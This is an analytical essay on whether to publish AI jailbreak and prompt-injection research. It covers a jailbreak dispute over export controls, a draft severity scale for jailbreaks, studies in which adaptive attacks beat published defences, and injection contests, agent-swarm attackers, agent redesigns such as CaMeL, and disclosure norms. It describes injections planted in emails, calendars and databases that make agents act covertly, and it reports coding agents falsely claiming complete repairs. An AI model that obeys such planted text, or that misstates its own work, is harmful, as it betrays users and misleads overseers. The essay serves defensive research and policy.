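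The two sides were partly arguing about different quantities. Anthropic compared the help that Fable 5 gave in Amazon's tests with the help available from other models and found almost no difference. Officials seem to have worried about what else the workaround might unlock. Amazon's tests could not settle that question, because they used flaws that people already knew about or had planted, and a model can find such flaws without using its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic states that the workaround exposed none of those abilities, but its published comparison with weaker models is much better evidence that Fable 5 added little help in the tests.

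The officials had some grounds for concern. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). According to that documentation, Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

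Uplift may also have been only part of the government's motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the decision who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had not refused.

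The government's decision to lift the controls on 30 June does not prove that Anthropic had been right about the uplift, because by then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, which does not show what he thought of the risks on 12 June. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the original order.

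The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic's figures are right, attackers lose almost nothing because they can get the same help from Kimi or GPT-5.5, while some defenders lose time to false alarms. In the formula, the filter reduced D to remove a Δp that was already close to zero.

### The draft severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, it published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which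 security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with it than with existing tools, including other AI models, and the highest score requires expert-level output or a significant time saving for experts. Breadth measures how many different hacking tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, so one that is already public gets the highest score and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

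The assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. When each step on a scale is a multiple of the last, adding scores roughly multiplies the quantities they represent, much as the uplift formula does. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns level 0, whatever the other three scores would have been.

Assessors may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if one of the outputs is dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

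Anthropic explains the baseline using Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when, in the example, no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same discovery by a jailbroken model today would add zero capability because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from the other end of the scale, where Anthropic assigns a rating of 4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many hacking tasks.

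Measuring against today's tools makes sense for a company deciding how urgently to stop one jailbreak. If attackers can get the same help from five other models, an emergency repair to the sixth achieves little. But the scale shares the weakness Alaga and Chen describe. When only one model can find a new class of flaw, a jailbreak of that model is rated severe. Once several competitors can do the same, a jailbreak of any of them scores close to zero, although attackers are far better off than before. A government that watched only the scores would think the danger was falling. In the Fable 5 dispute, several of the models Anthropic used for comparison were its own earlier releases.

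Anthropic has an interest in how the scale works. It had just lost its newest product for almost three weeks over a jailbreak that its own tests would place at level 0. It is developing the scale with other members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud services also sell Fable 5. All four companies benefit if governments accept that a minor jailbreak is no reason to withdraw a model. They also know a lot about jailbreaks, and a scale that left out what attackers could already do would be worse. Assessors may only raise a level, which offers some protection against a company that wants a low score. But the result depends heavily on capability gain, which takes the most judgement to assess and which the developer is usually best placed to test.

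Hayum proposes four similar criteria: how many requests a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the help it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The main difference is that CAISI and the National Security Agency would apply them, by setting up a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. Such a process would have been useful in June, when the developer ran the published comparison and its critics in government did not publish one.

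### Scoring an attack-finding tool

Suppose a university team has written a program that searches for jailbreaks to get past models' safeguards against helping with hacking. The user names a target model and a task, and the program runs on rented hardware until it finds a jailbreak that works. The team applies the four criteria to judge how severe the harm from releasing the program would be.

| Criterion | The hypothetical tool | Likely score |
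|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unlocks rare expert help from the best-protected models, but nothing new from weakly protected ones | Anywhere from zero to the maximum, depending on the target |
| Breadth | Each jailbreak works on only a few tasks, but the tool can look for another one for each new task | Low for one jailbreak, high for the tool |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs some hardware but no skill with language models | High |
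| Discoverability | Only the team has it before release, and anyone can download it afterwards | Zero before release, the maximum after it |

Discoverability is the most useful of the four here because it depends on whether the team releases the tool. The tool exists in either case, and releasing it moves that one score from the bottom to the top. A team could work out the level with and without publication and include both in its impact statement.

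The other criteria fit less well because Anthropic designed the scale for a single technique that somebody has already found. An assessor who scored each of the program's jailbreaks separately might rate them all low, since each is narrow. But an attacker who has the program can use a new narrow jailbreak for each task instead of a broad one. Even if the developer's filter blocks every reported jailbreak, the program may keep finding replacements. That would be a good reason to raise the level, but the draft leaves that decision to the assessor.

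A jailbreak's score can fall with time, as the Log4Shell example shows, but a tool's can also rise. The tool might give attackers no new capabilities today, but next year someone could use it to attack a stronger model, or run it with one, and its capability gain could go from zero to the maximum without any change to the code. Because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, the team would record level 0 for a tool whose main danger lies in its future targets. The team could avoid this mistake by scoring the tool against the strongest model it can use, including one with restricted access, and setting a date to repeat the test.

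The scale does not cover tools that find prompt injections. Its measure of capability gain concerns what a model will help an attacker do, but the harm from a prompt injection comes from what the victim's own agent can access. An agent with access to a company's bank account is dangerous to hijack even if it has no hacking ability.

The scale also has nothing that corresponds to D. It rates the danger of a jailbreak to help a developer decide how quickly to respond, which doesn't require counting benefits to defenders. A team deciding whether to release a tool does have to count them. Two programs could both score 4 even though the case for publishing one is much stronger, because it finds weaknesses that developers then remove from their next models, while the other finds weaknesses that nobody can remove.

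## Does publication lead to safer designs?

Publishing an attack gives defenders a lasting benefit, the D in the uplift formula, only if the people who build or defend AI systems learn from the paper, they change a system in response, and the change holds up against the next attack. Impact statements often take this benefit for granted, but attackers still have the paper if any of these steps fails.

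Publication can lead developers to repair a system or redesign it. A repair makes an existing system more resistant to attacks, for example by training its model on published ones. A redesign rebuilds an agent so that text from a stranger cannot trigger a dangerous action, even when the text fools the model. Repairs require many working attacks, whereas a redesign mainly requires knowing which kinds of failure recur.

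### Twelve defences that had seemed to work

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The defences added instructions to the model's prompt, trained the model on known attacks, filtered its inputs or outputs, or ran a hidden check that attackers were assumed not to know about. Two of the prompt-based defences had let through only about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks beat each of them over 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. The most effective filter still failed 71% of the time. One hidden check failed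 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know it was there, and 95% of the time against one who had read about it.

Nasr and colleagues adapted existing kinds of attack to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power. They also held a contest with over 500 participants. On a sample of cases that both the participants and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

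These conditions favoured the attacker. The search often had access to a filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. The rates therefore don't predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed, and Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But a company that chose one of these defences because of its near-zero score would have been badly misled.

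### Did defence researchers learn the lesson?

Tramèr and colleagues had already published this lesson in 2020, with code, after breaking thirteen defences for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers who turned to language models had largely forgotten it and were testing defences less rigorously than image researchers had a decade earlier. The lesson had not spread to a neighbouring field after five years of open publication, which is strong evidence that the second step can fail.

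Since then, the record has been mixed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison on seven of the twelve defences. It warns that a defence chosen for its score against fixed attacks can fail once attackers adapt to it, and it presents a new defence designed to withstand such attackers. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds launched more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

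By contrast, *RAISED* (2026), a defence published a year after the paper by Nasr and colleagues, claims resistance only to fixed attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack tool, but the tool never came close enough to success to learn from its attempts. They rightly did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

Old research can also be hard to use. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that proposed defences for image classifiers and linked to code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code from only 46. They then asked AI agents to break 51 of these defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

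Published attacks had already broken some of the real defences. When Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the paper describing how a defence had been broken, the agent's success rate did not improve significantly. Publishing an attack does little for a reader who cannot apply it. But this finding is from early 2025, and the agents in *Claudini* made very good use of published methods a year later, so difficulty applying them is probably a much smaller obstacle now.

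### Repairing models with known attacks

The largest public source of prompt injections is a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply. In one, a user asked for a list of urgent emails, and the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its reply.

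Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so a real attacker with a single try would probably do worse. But an agent that handles thousands of outside messages a day gives attackers many tries.

The organisers released their data in stages:

| Who received it | What they received |
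|---|---|
| Everyone | The test environment, and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that failed against every closed model |
| Companies that took part | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The British and American government AI institutes | The full dataset |
| Researchers who ask | A test of their model against a selection of 2,679 attacks |

The results support this caution. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the selected attacks on Qwen worked on Opus. Attacks on the best-defended model were therefore the most dangerous to publish. The 95 public attacks may still work on Qwen and other open-weight models.

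The contest has since become a regular test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, further rounds ran until August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also paying for a public contest to attack the software that real products use to run their agents.

Developers have clearly become better at making models resist attacks from these contests. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that such attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Newer models may have improved for other reasons too, but this is close to the best evidence we could expect that developers fix the weaknesses these attacks expose.

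Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the improvement would hold against a stronger attacker. They built a system of 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agents had to make the target take an action unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the test, ran the attacking agents.

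| Target model | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more attacks than its predecessors, but attackers still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. When weaker Gemini models ran the attacking agents, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. A fix that works against current attacking models may therefore fail against later, stronger ones, even if nobody publishes anything new.

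The actions were mostly harmless, and Google had switched off the protections that normally surround its models. Both choices help isolate the model's own weakness, but they make the figures a poor estimate of the danger to users of a finished product.

Repairing a model also seems to work better when it is trained against new attacks rather than a list of old ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that in research on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, while generating new attacks during training gave some. OpenAI followed the second approach when it trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defending agents that were learning at the same time. If this is the right way to repair a model, published attack prompts are less useful to developers than a tool that keeps producing new ones.

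### Redesigning the agent

Redesign starts from the assumption that some attack will always fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that the aim is that once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

The simplest of their six designs is an agent that only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. Such a customer-service agent could send someone a link to their last order, but no message could make it do anything not on the list. In another design, a separate model reads each file in a folder and may answer only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause that model to count it as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent email the other files to a stranger.

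CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, applies the idea to more general agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the user's boss:

1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools. It has not seen the calendar. It writes a short program that fetches today's entries, has them formatted, and emails the result to the boss's address.
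2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the calendar entries and stores them under a label, so that the planning model can refer to them without ever reading them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the entries and turns them into a tidy message.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks where each piece of information came from and whether the rules allow it to go to this recipient.

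If a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward private files, the second model may be misled by the instruction, but it cannot forward files. The planning model, which could act on the instruction, never receives it. The program has no step for forwarding files, and nothing in the calendar can add one. The stranger can still corrupt the text of the message to the boss, so the design only limits the damage.

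*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the solution to SQL injection. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of each database command before adding the user's text, not by getting better at recognising malicious input. The database could then no longer treat the text as part of the command. In an AI agent, software outside the model has to provide that separation.

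### Did published attacks prompt the redesign?

CaMeL came out seven months before Nasr and colleagues published their attacks on twelve defences, so those results cannot have inspired it. Willison had already proposed separating a planning model from a reading model in 2023, a year after he named prompt injection.

Earlier publications did contribute to safer designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite public accounts of real prompt injections that exposed data or took control of software, and the failure of image researchers to solve adversarial examples after more than ten years of trying. This public record gave them a reason to stop relying on the model for defence. They did not need a tool that produces attacks to reach that conclusion, and a few clear demonstrations would probably have been enough.

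*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows the connection between attack and redesign most clearly. It studies groups of agents that give each other work. The team built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database made the system also email the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data when it came from a tool, but when one agent put the text into a request to another, the second agent treated it as an instruction from its user.

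The team then changed the design so that agents must pass instructions and data to each other separately, and software blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. In tests on five models, with 949 attack cases each, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0% with the new design. Every attack that worked against the separately protected agents exploited the weakness the team had identified.

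The same researchers found the attack and designed the remedy, so they could learn from the attack without publishing it, but they needed the published design of CaMeL. Publishing a defence in enough detail for others to break it may improve safety as much as publishing an attack does.

### What redesign costs

CaMeL makes agents less useful, though estimates of the loss vary widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite its original test, in which an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% without the defence. The agent using CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

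The loss seems to be greater for weak models, because the planning model has to write a correct program for data it cannot see. In *AgentSys* (2026), an agent that combined CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini resisted every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* proposes a rival design, so its developers had an interest in showing CaMeL's weaknesses. Peters-Gill and colleagues had no such interest, and they also found that CaMeL reduced the success rate on a set of professional tasks. The average reduction was 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their own addition for groups of agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

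Even these figures may overstate how well the design works. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed plan fails when something unexpected happens. An agent that repairs software, for instance, cannot know in advance which files it will have to read. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular test of this kind, require the agent to change its plan, so a design that cannot do so loses few points. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most cannot handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

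Xiang and colleagues would let agents change their plans if a model approves each change. To make this model hard to fool, they would show it only a short, structured description of the change, not the raw text. Allowing changes would restore some usefulness but also some of the risk, because untrusted text could again influence what the agent does.

A repaired agent can still do nearly anything, but it sometimes follows instructions from strangers. Redesigning the agent makes it safer but leaves it unable to do some of the jobs customers want, which is probably a worthwhile tradeoff if the agent pays invoices. Publishing more attacks may make companies take the risk more seriously, but it does not make a restricted agent more useful.

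### Will the redesigns survive?

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested redesigned agents as they once tested the twelve broken defences, with attacks chosen before the defence existed. They ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action an agent takes against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The team used one small model and one handmade attack, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

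*INFUSE* (2026) reports less favourable results. It adapted Progent and a design like CaMeL to agents that work through a computer's command line, and neither measurably reduced the success rate of attacks. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where usefulness was measured. The paper cautions that other versions of the two designs might do better. SecAlign was the only added defence that helped.

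The *INFUSE* result shows that a good principle gives no protection if developers enforce it in the wrong place. Outsiders can discover such mistakes only if they have access to the design and a capable attack tool. The result does not show that retraining beats redesign, because the failure rate of SecAlign, the retrained model, rose from 2% to 96% when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it.

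### Attack and repair in ordinary software

Software developers have long experience of fixing reported flaws, so the last two steps might be easier for them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested this with AI agents in October 2026, in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They studied flaws in ordinary programs, not attacks on AI models.

The team prepared five software environments with flaws that had no public explanation or repair, so agents could not look up the answer. Four contained flaws the team had investigated, including some it had reported privately to the software's makers, and the fifth was a variant the team had constructed. Seven agents, each a model combined with supporting software, tried both to exploit and to repair each flaw. Programs written by the researchers, not AI judges, scored the work from 0 to 1, and a repair had to leave the software working.

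| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. The two tasks have different standards for success, so the direction of each gap is more informative than its size. The team also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, but that difference was too small to be conclusive.

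In repeated contests where the attacker could read the defender's repair, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. That count may overstate the attacker's success, because the attacker also won if the repair stopped the software from working. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail, so they cannot say how many repairs an attacker got around. A separate measurement is easier to interpret. After a defender had stopped the original attack, another attack still worked in 92 of 524 tests (about 18%), though some of those tests involved unfinished repairs.

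The agents were also poor judges of their own work. Across the five environments, agents reported a complete repair in 12 cases where the team knew the score, and 9 of those repairs did not earn full marks. A developer who reads about an attack, asks an agent to fix the flaw and believes its report may wrongly think the system is safe.

This does not show that AI helps attackers more than defenders overall. The team chose software in its own area of expertise, and repair scores were clearly higher in two other environments, which tested cryptography. But an impact statement should not assume that a flaw has been repaired because an attack on it was published, even when developers know how to repair the target program.

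### Could defenders have learned as much in private?

Nasr and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that attackers could misuse their automated method, but argue that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous". They say that without public testing tools, people will deploy defences that only appear to work. A sceptic could reply that private reports to the affected developers, or gated access to the tools, would have prevented this with less risk.

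The sceptic is mostly right about repairs, which defenders can often make without the attacks being published. OpenAI strengthened its models with an attacker that outsiders cannot use. Gray Swan gave companies the attacks on their own models without showing most of them to the public. The same seems to be true of ordinary software. Heldt and colleagues withheld their attacks from the public, but when they told agents where in the code a flaw was, as a private report might, repair scores rose in three of the five environments and stayed the same in the other two.

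Private reports would have worked much less well for the main finding of Nasr and colleagues, which concerned a problem with how a whole field tested its work. They could have written to the designers of all twelve defences, but people designing later defences would not have heard about the problem. A company deciding whether to buy a filter would not have known that the filter's near-zero score meant so little. To reach these people, the finding had to be public, along with enough of the method for others to believe and repeat it.

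It is less clear whether publication leads to better redesigns. Five of the people who designed CaMeL also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so some of the best designers already know a lot about attacks and would lose little if others stopped publishing them. But Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a small company, could run an independent test because Progent and its benchmark were public. If only people inside large laboratories had the tools for such tests, they would be checking each other's designs and sometimes their own.

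Secrecy already makes such checks difficult. Kurakin and colleagues report that researchers can rarely repeat adaptive attacks when a new model comes out, because most teams withhold their code or trained attackers for fear of misuse. They found only one public tool they could run, Meta's Prompt Siren. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model with its normal protections, while a modest version of their own system succeeded in 6. Both figures are low, but a developer who relied on the public tool would get a much more reassuring result than Google did, and might therefore see no need for a redesign.

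Gated access could close part of this gap. Gray Swan offers to test models against its collection of attacks on request, but those attacks are fixed. A model that resists them can still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Outside developers would benefit more if a company such as OpenAI ran its own adaptive attacker against their agents.

Kurakin and colleagues also gave some attacking agents a collection of strategies that had worked on an older model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the agents, the collection reduced the target's resistance from 91% to 73%. With the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon, resistance barely changed, from 35% to 34%. This suggests that publishing such a collection would mainly help testers who cannot afford the best models, and attackers with the same limitation.

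## Do the disclosure rules of computer security fit AI agents?

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software doesn't have to choose between publishing it at once and staying silent. Coordinated disclosure offers a third course, which usually has five steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the software's maker a description of the flaw, often with a demonstration.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and decides how serious it is.
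3. The two agree on a publication date, typically weeks or months away. Until then the researcher keeps quiet, a period known as an embargo.
4. The maker writes a repair, tests it and sends it to users.
5. The researcher publishes when the repair is out or the deadline passes, and gets credit for the discovery.

Anthropic follows a version of these disclosure rules when its models find flaws in other people's software. It tells the maintainers as soon as possible, then aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a fix is available.

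Software makers generally preferred to keep flaws secret until they were ready, and some were never ready. Researchers who lost patience published everything immediately, which forced the makers to act but gave attackers the flaw on the same day. Coordinated disclosure gives the maker time, and its deadline preserves the researcher's right to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a "hard-won compromise" that followed a long struggle between the two sides. When several makers share a flaw, a neutral body can run the process, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988.

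The disclosure procedure depends on four conditions: the researcher must know who is responsible for the software, the flaw must be bounded enough for the maker to locate it and test whether it is gone, a repair must be possible, and the repair must reach users. A flaw that exposes saved passwords in a popular web browser meets all four, because one company makes the browser, can correct the faulty code and can update most copies within days. Attacks on AI agents often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

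### Why software favours disclosure

Security specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tries to explain when each slogan is right. He also contrasted the two in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message announcing the article to a mailing list for security researchers.

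*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises Swire's view that the case for disclosure depends on whether secrecy can last and whether outsiders can help. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who hear of one can correct the code. But an army gains nothing by publishing a map of its minefield, because outsiders have little to teach it. One factor in Swire's model, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack (*Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). Swire ranks such factors as high or low rather than giving them numbers.

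Attackers can learn a lot from repeated attempts on most AI models. Anyone with an account can try an input, read the answer and adjust the next attempt, so a developer can't expect a weakness to stay hidden for long. Developers have also learned a good deal from outsiders, such as the government testers who found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In both respects, an AI model is much more like software than like a minefield.

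Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected on the same mailing list to Swire's claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone hacks them. The objection applies with some force to agents, because a successful prompt injection may leave no trace in the agent's reply. Companies that cannot detect attacks need researchers to report them even more.

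Shevlane and Dafoe ask what defenders can do with the knowledge. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Other teams used arguments from the same field to defend releasing similar models in full. Shevlane and Dafoe later warned both sides that conclusions borrowed from computer security might not hold for AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defence because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and it spreads automatically.

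The best counterexample to computer security's disclosure rules involves door locks. In many hotels and offices, each lock opens with either its own key or a master key. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with a single ordinary key could work out the master key. The only simple and complete fix was to give up master keys, which building managers find useful, and nobody could update millions of doors remotely. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although he had done what was normal in his own field.

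Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. But they were mainly concerned with AI as a weapon against society. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Automated attack discovery targets AI systems instead, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight. Their general conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for some attacks on AI, but they were right to ask whether a weakness is superficial or fundamental and whether one party can impose the solution on everyone.

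### One weakness, many makers

Some flaws in agents pass these tests easily. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six AI coding assistants. A malicious project could mislead a user into approving changes to files outside the project, and in the worst case the attacker could run programs on the user's computer. Wiz reported the flaw to all six makers. By July 2026 Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed their products, and two smaller companies were still working on theirs.

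The sixth, Anthropic, disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, though it had added warnings nine days before Wiz's report arrived. Coordinated disclosure worked fairly well here because the flaw was in the ordinary program code around the model. The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability is more typical of AI. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) anticipated such disputes and proposed a formal step in which someone other than the maker decides whether a reported issue is valid.

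Jailbreaks are harder to report because one technique can work on many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. The researcher has to contact each company separately, and the forms range from 7 to 53 fields. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

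A jailbreak that works on every company's models needs wider notice than a software flaw, but it also needs tighter secrecy because telling more companies increases the chance of a leak. CERT/CC has long dealt with this problem in software that several makers share. It has less experience with a company gaining an advantage over competitors by fixing its own model before they fix theirs.

Telling the maker of an open-weight model about a weakness may not protect anyone, because old copies stay in use. The companies that built products on those copies are the ones who need to know, because they can add a filter or restrict what an agent may do. Nobody keeps a full list of these companies, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them, although attackers will read it too. Researchers who find such a weakness should warn that it exists some time before publishing a working attack.

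### When there is no system to report to

Researchers sometimes find a weakness before anyone has built the product it would endanger. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies world models, which predict an action's effects so that an agent can check the action before carrying it out. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may approve a command that deletes files or exposes private data.

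The team wrote 700 short test programs and compared each model's prediction with the result on a real computer. Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the output correctly 48% of the time, and Meta's Code World Model 23%. On programs that depended on the network or connected devices, Qwen's accuracy was only 5%. But the models were surprisingly resistant to hidden instructions, and Qwen predicted 96% of the outputs correctly in those tests.

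Imgrund and colleagues released all the test programs and the code that generated them. In their ethics statement, they call the risk limited because they published no complete attack on an agent and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model.

This is a good argument for publishing early. Companies that have not yet built such an agent can easily plan for the weakness, but a warning would be much harder to act on after a million people had installed one. However, the argument covers only public agents, and it will stop holding when the first such product appears, because the test programs will still be online. There were also makers to contact even though there was no agent, since both world models are public. The ethics statement does not mention telling Alibaba or Meta.

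It is unclear what those companies could have repaired. Some of the errors come from outdated knowledge, and more training or better information would reduce them. Others are fundamental, because no program can work out how long every other program will take to run, as Alan Turing's 1936 work implies, and no model can reliably predict an outcome that depends on chance. For these errors, Imgrund and colleagues mostly recommend limiting the agent and the computer it controls, so future designers of agents need the paper most, and an embargo would have kept it from them.

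### Weaknesses without a complete repair

Prompt injection resembles the master key, because attackers exploit the same ability that makes an agent useful. Repairs and redesigns reduce the danger, but no developer can eliminate it by correcting one line of code.

Coordinated disclosure still works for a particular prompt injection against a particular product, because the maker can block that attack, remove a dangerous permission or require the user's approval. It works badly for the general weakness that such attacks exploit. If publication has to wait for a repair, it will never happen. A 90-day deadline that passes with nothing repaired protects people only if companies used the time to restrict their agents.

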